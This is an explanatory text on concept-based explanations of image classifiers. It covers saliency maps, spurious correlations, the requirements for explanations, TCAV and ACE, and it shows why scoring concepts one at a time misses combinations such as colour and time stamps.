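# Explaining image classifiers with many concepts at once

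## Image classifiers, concepts and global explanations

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an X-ray as "pneumonia" or "healthy", or a photograph of a bird as one of several hundred species. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, and no programmer writes down the rules they follow. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Inspecting the finished weights does not reveal which properties of an image matter for a class.

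Researchers in explainable AI sometimes explain an image classifier's decisions using concepts, which are visual properties that a person can recognise and name, such as a wheel, a stripe or the colour orange. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, used the example of a classifier that tells ambulances from moving vans. An auditor might ask whether it recognises an ambulance by the cross sign and the flashing light, or by the blue sky behind the vehicle. If it relies on the sky, it will fail on a rainy day. The researchers ran two standard networks, Inception V3 and VGG16, on 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images, with equal numbers of ambulances and moving vans. They ran the networks first as already trained on ImageNet, then after further training on the two vehicle classes alone, which they expected to make the networks rely more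 on background features.

### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for VGG16, has 150,528 numbers. The first layer multiplies small neighbourhoods of these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as one that sets negative results to zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. The numbers that an inner layer computes for an image are that layer's activations. In the early layers, an activation measures how strongly a simple pattern, such as an edge, occurs at one place in the image. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* had five layers of this kind, then a layer of 4,096 activations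 with no spatial layout, and finally 1,000 scores, one for each class.

A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For two classes with scores S(ambulance) and S(van) it reads:

P(ambulance) = exp S(ambulance) / (exp S(ambulance) + exp S(van))

With scores of 3 and 1, the classifier gives "ambulance" a probability of 88 percent. Any pattern of pixels that reliably appears with the label will raise the score, even if the pattern has nothing to do with what an ambulance is for.

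### Right for a wrong reason

Suppose most of the ambulances in a set of training images appear under a clear sky, while most of the vans appear in front of houses. Blue pixels at the top of the image then predict the label well, and a network can learn to detect them more easily than the small cross on an ambulance. A spurious correlation is a link like this between a feature and a class, which holds in the training images but not in the world.

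*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the term more widely, for any link between a class and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often in the real world too, but a landbird photographed in front of a lake is still a landbird. A photographer's signature that occurs only on the waterbird pictures is the narrower case, where the link is an accident of how the images were collected. According to the survey, training encourages a classifier to rely on both kinds of link, because the labels give the right answer but not the reason for it. When the background is easier to learn than the bird, the classifier tends to learn the background instead.

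Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that about a fifth of the horse pictures in a benchmark of 9,963 images carried a source tag, a line of text near the edge of the image. Many researchers had used the benchmark without noticing this. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, built on summary statistics of image patches known as Fisher vectors. Both reached excellent accuracy on horses. But when they cut out the tag, the older classifier's support for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

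Accuracy on test images often fails to expose such a classifier, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and share its accidental correlations, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They give the example of a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. Hospitals with more pneumonia patients had different markers, so the detector did well until someone used it at other hospitals.

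*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) tests whether a classifier relies on a cue by comparing the predicted class's score on the original image with its score on a matched image from which the cue has been removed. If the score drops, the cue counts as evidence. For example, if removing the blue sky lowers the ambulance score from 3 to 1.2 while the van score stays at 1, the classifier relied heavily on the sky, even though it still predicts "ambulance" with a probability of 55 percent. Wang and Lu also replaced the activations at the cue's position, layer by layer, with those from the image without the cue. This removed most of the cue's effect up to a certain depth but changed little in later layers, which suggests that the cue's influence may no longer be confined to its original position by then.

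### What a saliency map shows

The most common tool for finding out what mattered to one prediction is the saliency map, which marks the pixels that influenced it most. Simonyan and colleagues computed it from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Each pixel has three colour values and so three derivatives, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a cruder technique for the same purpose, which involves covering parts of the image and seeing how the output changes.

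A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction on one image. It shows where the influential pixels are, but not what about them mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially a black eye and a red stripe. The viewer has to guess whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered. Similarly, a bright patch on the side of an ambulance may stand for the cross, the orange paint, the lettering or the door.

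The guesses are often poor. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked non-experts to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected a prediction. With maps from Integrated Gradients, a refinement of the derivative method, participants detected the border's influence in 53.7 percent of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 49.7 percent of the cases where it did not, close to the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. With Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarser maps, the figures were 74.9 and 52.6 percent. Participants using Integrated Gradients did worst but reported the highest confidence. The task was also fairly easy, because participants knew which feature to look for and it was always in the same place.

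### Why fifty maps are not a global explanation

The auditor's question is about ambulances in general, so it calls for a global explanation, which describes how the classifier behaves over a class of images or a whole dataset. "Across ambulance photographs, the classifier relies on a cross together with a light" is a global explanation, while "on this photograph the cross raised the score" is a local one. It seems natural to look for the global pattern by making saliency maps of fifty ambulance photographs and comparing them.

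Averaging the maps does not work, as Lapuschkin and colleagues show with ships. The wheelhouse mattered most in one picture and the sails or the bow in others, but the average map highlights the centre of the image, because that is where photographers put ships. Averaging would blur flashing lights in the same way.

Somebody therefore has to go through the maps one at a time and name the marked areas. One person writes "flash light", another "siren" and a third "blue lamp", so before anyone can count, someone must merge these into one concept and decide whether an "orange stripe" is also a "stripe". The auditor also needs a record for each image, because totals don't show whether two concepts occur together. If the cross and the light each appear in thirty of the fifty maps, they could coincide in as few as ten images or in all thirty. Fifty maps of vans must be labelled too, bringing the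 total to a hundred, because a wheel marked in forty ambulance maps helps tell ambulances from vans only if it is marked more or less often in the van maps.

Balayn and colleagues measured how long people take to name concepts in saliency maps for their method SECA, which runs statistics over those concepts. They paid crowd workers to draw boxes around the marked areas and describe them. A worker took 28 minutes on average to annotate a set of ten maps, and three workers annotated each set. At that rate, fifty maps take seven hours of labour and a hundred take fourteen, not counting the time needed to merge the workers' vocabulary.

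Fifty maps may also be too few. If a source tag appears on a fifth of the images, about ten of the maps should contain it, but if it appears on one image in fifty, there is a 36 percent chance that a random fifty contain none. Close inspection can also miss a pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all twenty classes of their benchmark by hand and missed that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image. They found this only after a program had sorted the maps into groups.

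Software can thus take over part of the work, but not the choice of words. That program, which sorts maps by similarity, produced four groups for the horse pictures, two of which showed the same source tag, one in upright and the other in horizontal photographs. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, object that such groups depend on position rather than meaning, so a watermark that appears in four corners would look like four different things. They use a second model to outline named parts of each image, then average the saliency inside each part. In a test with horses and zebras, they stamped watermarks on a varying share of the zebra training images. The watermark stood out in their tables once about 15 percent of the zebra images had it, while accuracy stayed roughly stable up to 25 percent, so the tables revealed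 the problem earlier than a drop in accuracy would have. However, the tables include only parts that were named in advance. A chatbot proposed twelve names for each class, and Hinns and Martens edited the lists, adding "watermark" themselves for this test.

### Concepts and post-hoc methods

A concept can be an object, a part, a colour, a texture or a combination of these. It differs from an image patch, which can show several concepts at once. For example, a cut-out of an ambulance's side shows the concepts "orange", "stripe" and "door". One concept also covers many patches, since a texture or an object part abstracts over diverse arrangements of pixels, as Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*.

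A concept also differs from an activation. An activation is a number without a name, and a high activation does not show that a concept raises the score for the class in question. Achtibat and colleagues found several groups of activations in one network that all responded to buttons and keys. On pictures of remote controls, the groups for round buttons raised the score for "remote control", while the groups for the typical layout of a keyboard lowered it.

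Concept explanations are limited by definition, because a classifier can also use traces that people can't see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet's training images so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting. When they made this link strong, the trained network did worse on ordinary test images and better on test images compressed in the same pattern. If the ambulance pictures had all come from one camera, a list of crosses, lights and skies could miss the decisive feature.

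All the techniques described so far are post-hoc methods, which explain an existing classifier without retraining it. The alternative is a model built to be interpretable from the start, such as a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts like "cross" and "light" and then derives the class from them. Balayn and colleagues note that converting an existing classifier into such a model can take a lot of resources and may lower its accuracy.

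Post-hoc explanations can be local or global. A saliency map is local, whereas concept activation vectors, which measure how sensitive a class score is to one chosen concept, give a global result. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Visual-TCAV* that this global result does not show where the concept appears in a given image or how much it contributes to a given prediction.

This leaves four questions about explaining the ambulance classifier. What does an auditor need from an explanation in order to act on it? Is it enough to score the cross, the light and the sky one at a time, or does the classifier respond to them in combination? Does the auditor already have a suspicion about the sky to test, or must somebody search without one? Does only the engineer who trained the network need to understand the result, or also the people who will rely on it when they send out ambulances?

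## What an explanation of an image classifier should provide

Before approving the ambulance classifier, an auditor needs an explanation that is true, affordable, and readable without training in machine learning. It must also answer the question about the sky. Balayn and colleagues designed SECA around five such requirements: intelligibility, effortlessness, utility, fidelity, and scalability at a reasonable cost.

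### The five requirements

Intelligibility means that users can understand the explanation. SECA therefore gives its results in words, such as "cross", while some other methods give image patches that the user has to name. An experimenter can measure intelligibility by showing people the explanation and a new photograph and asking which class the classifier will choose. Effortlessness means that understanding the explanation takes as little mental work as possible, and an experimenter can measure it by timing people on the same task. SECA saves the auditor work partly by passing it to the crowd workers who name the concepts. These workers rated the parts of their task between 3.1 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 5 (difficult).

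Utility means that a method supports both validation and exploration. Validation tests a specific hypothesis about what the classifier relies on, while exploration looks for what it relies on without starting from a hypothesis. To measure utility, an experimenter could hide a cue in the training images, then count how many auditors confirm the cue when told what to look for and how many find it without being told.

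Fidelity means that the explanation describes the classifier's behaviour correctly and comprehensively. It is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain what a trained network relies on. Balayn and colleagues addressed this by adding an artificial cue to a collection of pedestrian photographs. They stamped a date on the pictures of one sex and a date with the time on those of the other, then trained a network to tell men from women. Accuracy close to 100 percent on the training images suggested that the network had learned to use the stamps, so a correct explanation had to mention the hour or the minute.

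The last requirement is that the method handle many images at a reasonable cost. SECA's main expense is annotation, so Balayn and colleagues compared the results from smaller sets of annotated images with those from 400, and found that about 300 were enough. They argued that SECA's explanations are intelligible and effortless, but did not test them on the people meant to use them.

Soilis (2020), one of the researchers, had drawn up an earlier list of requirements in his master's thesis, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*. He asked that a method work with any network, answer both local and global questions, handle complex questions, cover objects and their attributes, be convenient, and require little expertise. Fidelity was not among these six requirements, and he rated competing methods without it, though he did test whether his own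 method found planted cues.

Balayn and colleagues also want a method to handle the presence, absence and combination of concepts at varying granularity. Absence matters in their stamped photographs because every photograph carried a date, so only the missing time distinguished the pictures with just a date. In another version, pictures of women had either a white date or a yellow date with the time, while pictures of men had either a yellow date or a white date with the time. If all four stamps are equally common, a classifier can't use the colour alone or the presence of the time alone to predict the class, but it can use both together.

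Granularity is how finely an explanation divides concepts. A classifier might rely on an ambulance's overall shape or on its sign and flashing light. An auditor who can only ask about "vehicle" and "background" cannot tell which.

### A longer list

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed several hundred papers on explainable AI and described twelve properties of a good explanation. *EXCODER* (2026), which deals with time-series classifiers, draws on this list to choose its tests. Most of the properties roughly match one of the five requirements.

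| Property | What it means for the ambulance classifier | Nearest of the five requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The classifier does rely on the concepts named | Fidelity |
| Completeness | The explanation covers most of the classifier's behaviour | Fidelity |
| Consistency | The same classifier and images give the same explanation | None |
| Continuity | Nearly identical photographs give similar explanations | None |
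| Contrastivity | The auditor learns why "ambulance" and not "van" | None |
| Covariate complexity | The features are recognisable and combine in simple ways | Intelligibility |
| Compactness | The explanation is short | Effortlessness |
| Composition | The format and wording are clear | Intelligibility |
| Confidence | The explanation includes a measure of certainty | None |
| Context | The explanation suits the auditor's needs and knowledge | Utility |
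| Coherence | The explanation agrees with what people know about ambulances | None |
| Controllability | The auditor can question or correct the explanation | Utility, in part |

Nauta and colleagues left running time and similar measures out of the twelve properties because they do not directly affect the quality of an explanation. But these measures determine whether an auditor with a fixed budget can get an explanation at all. Consistency would be a useful addition to the five. SECA works from a random sample of images, so two runs can give different results, and the auditor should know how much they differ.

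It also helps to split fidelity into correctness and completeness. A saliency map that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct, but it is probably far from complete. Marking the whole image would cover everything the classifier used, but it would probably also mark many irrelevant pixels as important.

Nauta and colleagues use "fidelity" more narrowly, to mean how often an explanation and a classifier give the same predictions. Such agreement does not prove that the explanation is correct. Suppose every ambulance in a collection of photographs has a cross on it and blue sky behind it, and no van has either. The rule "a cross means an ambulance" will then match the classifier's answer on every photograph, even if the classifier uses only the sky.

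### Testing with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels for evaluating explanations. At one level, application-grounded evaluation, experts perform their real task. For example, an experimenter could count the faults that auditors find in the ambulance classifier with and without SECA's results. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend checking how much a human-written explanation would have helped.

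A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the classifier's output, or work out what change to an image would change the output. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses something a computer can measure, such as the number of concepts in the explanation. It takes few resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that explanations of this type are understandable. SECA's tests with planted stamps are functionally grounded.

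Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced a new method, 22 percent included a study with users. Experts in the subject took part in 23 percent of those studies, so about one paper in twenty had a study with experts. A third of the papers supported their methods only with examples that looked convincing.

### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, or fidelity, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction applies equally to images.

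They imagine a program that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. The program highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, even though the explanations have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Similarly, an auditor would readily believe that a classifier recognises ambulances by the cross and the flashing light, even if it relied on the sky.

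The opposite case is a printout of the network's weights and arithmetic operations. It is accurate and complete, but the auditor cannot learn from it whether the sky matters.

An explanation can also be true and readable but implausible. Nauta and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A map that highlights the snow is correct, but it does badly in a test that compares the highlighted area with the outline of the animal. Such tests measure coherence, or agreement with what people expect, which was one of the two properties researchers measured most often in the papers under review. Coherence is a poor measure for an auditor, because an explanation that exposes a spurious correlation will usually look odd.

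Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure fidelity, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. They also reject users' success at a task as evidence of fidelity, because of cases like the highlighted punctuation. Doshi-Velez and Kim, by contrast, regard success at the real task as strong evidence that an explanation works.

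Both can be right, depending on the task. Someone who only has to decide whether to accept an answer can benefit from a false explanation. An auditor has to find out what the classifier relies on, and researchers can check whether the auditor succeeded if they planted the cue themselves. Achtibat and colleagues ran this kind of test with a black border. Planted cues tend to be obvious, though, so a method that finds a stamp on every photograph may still miss a slight preference for blue skies.

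Researchers have not settled on a better measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they assess faithfulness by various indirect means, which rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always be wrong for some inputs. An explanation of the ambulance classifier might hold for photographs taken by day, for instance, but fail for those taken at night.

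### What users of a bird app wanted

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Their experience with birds ranged from beginners to people who work with birds, and their experience with AI ranged from people who did not know that the app uses it to people who work with it every day. Each interview lasted about an hour and included a survey of what the participant wanted to know about the app.

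The interviewers then showed participants three real identifications, one correct and two wrong, with four kinds of explanation for each. These were a saliency map, a set of similar photographs from the training data, a list of concepts with numerical weights, and a display that drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched them to parts of other photographs. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they made up the explanations and told the participants they had done so.

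In the survey, participants were curious about almost everything, but ten of them would not have made much effort to find the answers. All participants wanted practical information that would help them get better results. Eight wanted the app to show its confidence. Six wanted a general understanding of what it could and could not do, and most of these had already done validation and exploration by hand. For example, they played it the sounds of other animals or removed the location from a recording to see whether the answer changed.

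Fourteen participants hoped to learn from the explanations how to identify birds themselves, a use that the five requirements do not cover. Seven would have used them to decide when to trust the app, and four to give it better photographs or recordings.

The boxes around matching parts were the most popular format, a favourite of 14 participants. Ten complained that the saliency maps were too coarse, often because they highlighted the whole bird. Many liked the lists of concepts, because birders describe birds in the same way. But four found concepts such as "long beak" too general, and one of them suggested birders' terms such as "rump" and "wingbars". The numbers also caused confusion, and one participant asked, "Is 1.7 good?"

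The interviews are good evidence of what these people liked, but not of what they would have understood. They also can't be used to judge fidelity, because the explanations were invented. Two participants asked whether such explanations would reflect how the app really worked, and another feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach people the wrong bird. Each explanation concerned a single identification, and a birdwatcher's needs differ from an auditor's. Kim and colleagues did not interview developers; a separate study in 2022 dealt with practitioners looking for bugs.

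### Where the requirements conflict

A complete explanation is hard to keep short. Balayn and colleagues' table for 300 pedestrian photographs had 78 visual elements, which can form 3,003 pairs, and more if the absence of an element also counts. People can handle only a small number of concepts, so SECA ranks concepts by a typicality score, which measures how strongly each one is associated with a predicted class. An auditor who reads only the top of the ranking may miss a rare but serious fault.

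Fidelity can conflict with the use of familiar words. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes a similar trade-off between how easy a model is to interpret and how well it represents the behaviour in question. In the Merlin interviews, some participants found the birds' feet uninteresting because few species differ in their feet. Kim and colleagues would therefore leave feet out of the explanations and choose the remaining parts with users and experts. If the app relied on feet, leaving them out would make its explanations more appealing but less faithful. Similarly, someone might remove "sky" from the vocabulary for ambulances because it has nothing to do with ambulances, and the auditor would never learn about the problem.

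Annotating images in fine detail takes more work, because annotators have to distinguish more things and sometimes look up the right word. Balayn and colleagues studied this with a network that classified pictures of lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish. When the annotators used only the word "background" for everything behind the animal, the results showed that the background mattered, but not which photographs to replace. When they used more precise words, the results singled out water, grass and plates.

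Detail can also mislead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the separate parts of the shark had typicality scores of about 0.65 or less, while background concepts reached 0.74. When the researchers merged the parts into one concept, the merged concept scored 0.83. They recommend a medium level of detail for checking whether a classifier works as intended, and the finest level for correcting it.

Any of these demands could reasonably come first. Nauta and colleagues report Herman's proposal to aim for correctness and completeness first and then adapt the explanation to its readers. The best argument for this order is that a designer who starts with a full account can shorten it and check what has been lost, but nobody can recover a concept, such as the sky, from an explanation that never included it. Fidelity also matters most when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge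 who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, where a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

The case for putting readers first is that an explanation has no effect if nobody reads it, and half of the Merlin users would have made little effort. Readers also differ in how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast bedside decisions, which leave little time for an explanation, with scientific work, where the user may be willing to spend hours on one. An ambulance dispatcher might gain more from one roughly accurate concept than from twenty exact ones.

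Keeping labour low should take priority when a classifier changes often. At the pace of SECA's crowd workers, annotating 300 images takes 42 hours of labour. A team that retrains weekly could hardly repeat this each time, and a rough weekly check might reveal a new reliance on the background sooner than a thorough yearly study.

For the auditor, however, an explanation that is easy to produce and read is worthless if it is false, because the auditor could then approve a classifier that fails in the rain. The fidelity required depends on the decision. One correct finding, such as a strong reliance on the sky, is enough to reject the classifier. To approve it, the auditor needs an explanation that is also complete, because it has to rule out other faults.

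## Scoring one concept at a time

To find out whether the ambulance classifier relies on the cross, the flashing light or the sky, an auditor can score each concept separately. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular method for this, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). With this post-hoc method, the auditor can test any concept that pictures can illustrate.

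### How TCAV works

The auditor first collects pictures that show the concept, such as crosses on various surfaces, and a set of random pictures for comparison. Neither set has to come from the classifier's training data. Kim and colleagues managed with 30 pictures per concept in one test, while Balayn and colleagues say 50 to 150 are needed.

The auditor then runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. If the layer has 1,000 activations, each picture becomes a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. A linear classifier, a simple model separate from the network under test, finds a flat boundary between the crosses and the random pictures. The concept activation vector, v, is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the crosses. Moving a photograph's activations along v makes them more like the activations of a cross.

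The next step is to take photographs of ambulances and calculate how the ambulance score would respond to such a move. Let f(x) be the activations for photograph x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns these activations into the ambulance score. The sensitivity S(x) is the directional derivative of h along v:

S(x) = limit, as ε approaches 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

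The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Suppose the layer had only two activations, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8). Then S would be 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, moving the activations slightly in the "cross" direction would raise the ambulance score for this photograph.

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's photographs for which S is positive:

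TCAV = (number of ambulance photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of ambulance photographs)

If S is positive for 90 out of 100 ambulances, the score is 0.9. A score near 0 means the concept counts against the class. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score as highly as one that dominates the prediction.

Any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even if both are random, so a high score can arise by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds* that the published software instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures. Testing for significance filters out some errors. In one layer of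 a network, for example, the concept "dotted" scored highly for zebras, but the result was not statistically significant.

### A test with captions

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could measure in another way. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. In one version of the data, the caption always named the object in the picture. In others, they replaced each caption with a random word with some probability, such as 30 percent. They trained four networks on different versions and tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the captions should do badly.

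Tests without captions showed that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognise cabs, and TCAV also gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, networks trained on less reliable captions did better without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the picture. Saliency maps were much less informative. Fifty people looked at maps from two of the networks and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

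This is good evidence that TCAV can show which of two competing cues a network relies on more. But when the captions were reliable, either cue was enough to identify the object, so the experiment did not test what happens when identifying the object requires two concepts together.

### How ACE finds concepts to score

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a program that looks for concepts by itself. ACE starts with about 50 images of one class and divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. Fifty images yield up to 7,250 segments.

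ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a normal input and runs it through the network. It then uses k-means clustering to group segments with similar activations in a late layer. One group might contain tyres and another pieces of road. ACE discards segments that fit their group badly, treats each remaining group as a concept, and uses its segments as the example pictures for TCAV.

For police vans, the network relied on the tyres and the police logo, but not on the asphalt. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and an auditor might never have thought to test for jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the basketball training images and found a jersey in 48.

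ACE's groups are coherent but have no names. When 30 people had to find the odd one out among six images, they succeeded 99 percent of the time with ACE's groups and 97 percent with concepts labelled by hand. But when asked to describe a group in one word, only 56 percent on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

Later work has improved the search for concepts but still scores each one separately. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the linear classifier with a faster calculation, which gave similar results within ACE. The most prominent concepts scored 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the original method. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues object in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* that ACE cuts up images without considering where the network responds, and that several of its groups may show nearly the same thing. Their program cuts out the areas with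 strong activations and merges similar concepts. It found between 4 and 12 concepts per class and gave each its own importance score.

ACE might therefore list a tyre, a stripe and a light for ambulances without showing whether the classifier needs the stripe and the light together. It could find such a pair only if both concepts appeared in the same segment. Balayn and colleagues point out that this would require patches showing, for example, a tyre next to a flashing light.

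### Three meanings of "multi-concept"

An explanation with several concepts may be a list of separate scores, a set of concepts that jointly accounts for the predictions, or a logical combination of concepts. Each type of explanation is used to answer a different question.

A list of separate scores might read "cross 0.9, light 0.8, sky 0.7". Each score describes one concept without regard to the others, and the list doesn't show how much of the classifier's behaviour the concepts cover together. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) warns that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to understand the predictions.

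A claim about a joint set applies to the concepts as a group. Suppose that knowing whether a photograph contains a cross, a light and blue sky is enough to recover the classifier's answer in 95 percent of cases. The three concepts are then nearly complete as a set, even if none of them would be much use alone. But completeness does not show how the concepts work together, such as whether the classifier needs all three or whether any one of them would be enough.

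A logical combination expresses the rule with AND, OR and NOT, as in "orange stripe AND light AND NOT chassis", an example from Balayn and colleagues. Such a rule can be exact but incomplete, covering only a few images.

### When every single score fails

The pedestrian photographs with coloured stamps, which Balayn and colleagues created, show why the distinction matters. Suppose there are 400 photographs, with each type of stamp on 100 of them:

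| Stamp | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White date | 100 | 0 |
| Yellow date with time | 100 | 0 |
| Yellow date | 0 | 100 |
| White date with time | 0 | 100 |

Yellow appears on 100 of the 200 women's photographs and 100 of the 200 men's, and so does the time. Knowing whether one of them is present therefore gives only a 50 percent chance of guessing the class correctly, but knowing this for both is always enough to determine the class.

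TCAV would run into the same problem. Imagine a layer with two activations. The first, y, is +1 for a yellow stamp and −1 for a white one. The second, t, is +1 if the time is present and −1 if it is absent. A network could then calculate the score for "woman" by multiplying them:

h = y × t

This gives +1 for both stamps used on women and −1 for both stamps used on men. The concept vector for "yellow" points along y, so the sensitivity to yellow is the derivative of h with respect to y, which is t. On the 100 women's photographs with a time, S is +1, because more yellow would support the right answer. On the 100 without a time, S is −1, because more yellow would make the stamp look like one used on men. The TCAV score for yellow is therefore 100/200, or 0.5.

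A concept with no influence is expected to get the same score, so an auditor using the t-test would dismiss yellow as irrelevant. The auditor would also dismiss the time, and would dismiss both concepts when testing the score for "man", even though the classifier uses only the colour and the time.

A real network would not give exactly 0.5, and the result would depend on the layer. If the class score is a weighted sum of the chosen layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so each run of TCAV gives either 0 or 1. If the vector for yellow has no consistent relationship to the class in that layer, some runs will give 0 and others 1, and the average may again be close to 0.5. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* explains that TCAV assumes a first-order relationship between concept and output, so it can miss concepts that matter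 only through an "exclusive or", as the colour and the time do here.

If the auditor collected pictures of yellow stamps with a time and tested the pair as one concept, the score in the imaginary layer would still be 0.5. The concept vector would point equally along y and t, giving a sensitivity of (y + t)/√2, which is positive for women with a yellow date and time but negative for women with a white date. The test could work in a later layer where the network has already merged colour and time into one activation, but the auditor would have to guess the right pair, find clean pictures of it and choose a suitable layer.

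A joint set would do better, because the concepts "yellow" and "time" together recover every prediction. A logical combination would also give the rule that the classifier predicts "woman" if the stamp is yellow and has a time, or if it is not yellow and has no time.

### What a concept vector may really represent

Even when concepts act independently, a vector labelled "cross" may represent something else. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied this in *Explaining Explainability* (2024) using artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, which let them control what the network had to learn.

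One problem is entanglement, where the vector for one concept also captures another. In one version of the images, only triangles could be red. Nicolson and colleagues then tested a network on the class "striped triangles", which can be any colour. TCAV gave high scores to stripes and triangles, but also to red. The network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not use red. Red scored high because its vector resembled the one for triangles. If most of the auditor's pictures of flashing lights also show crosses, the score for "light" could be too high for the same reason.

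The result can also depend on the layer. In the artificial images, the concept "cross" (a shape) counted in favour of one class in one layer and against it in the next, although the linear classifiers could detect shapes with over 93 percent accuracy in every layer. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues used a consistency score that is 1 if a concept's influence has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. Most results were fairly stable. The scores averaged 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, but 23 percent and 14 percent of them, respectively, were 0.5 or lower. An auditor who tests only one layer would miss a change in direction between layers.

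A concept vector also captures position, so one trained on pictures with stripes on the left represents "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. This can be useful when position helps define the class. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, vectors for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors, which correctly showed that the network's output depended on position. But if all the auditor's example crosses are in the centre of the picture, the vector may not represent a cross on the side of an ambulance.

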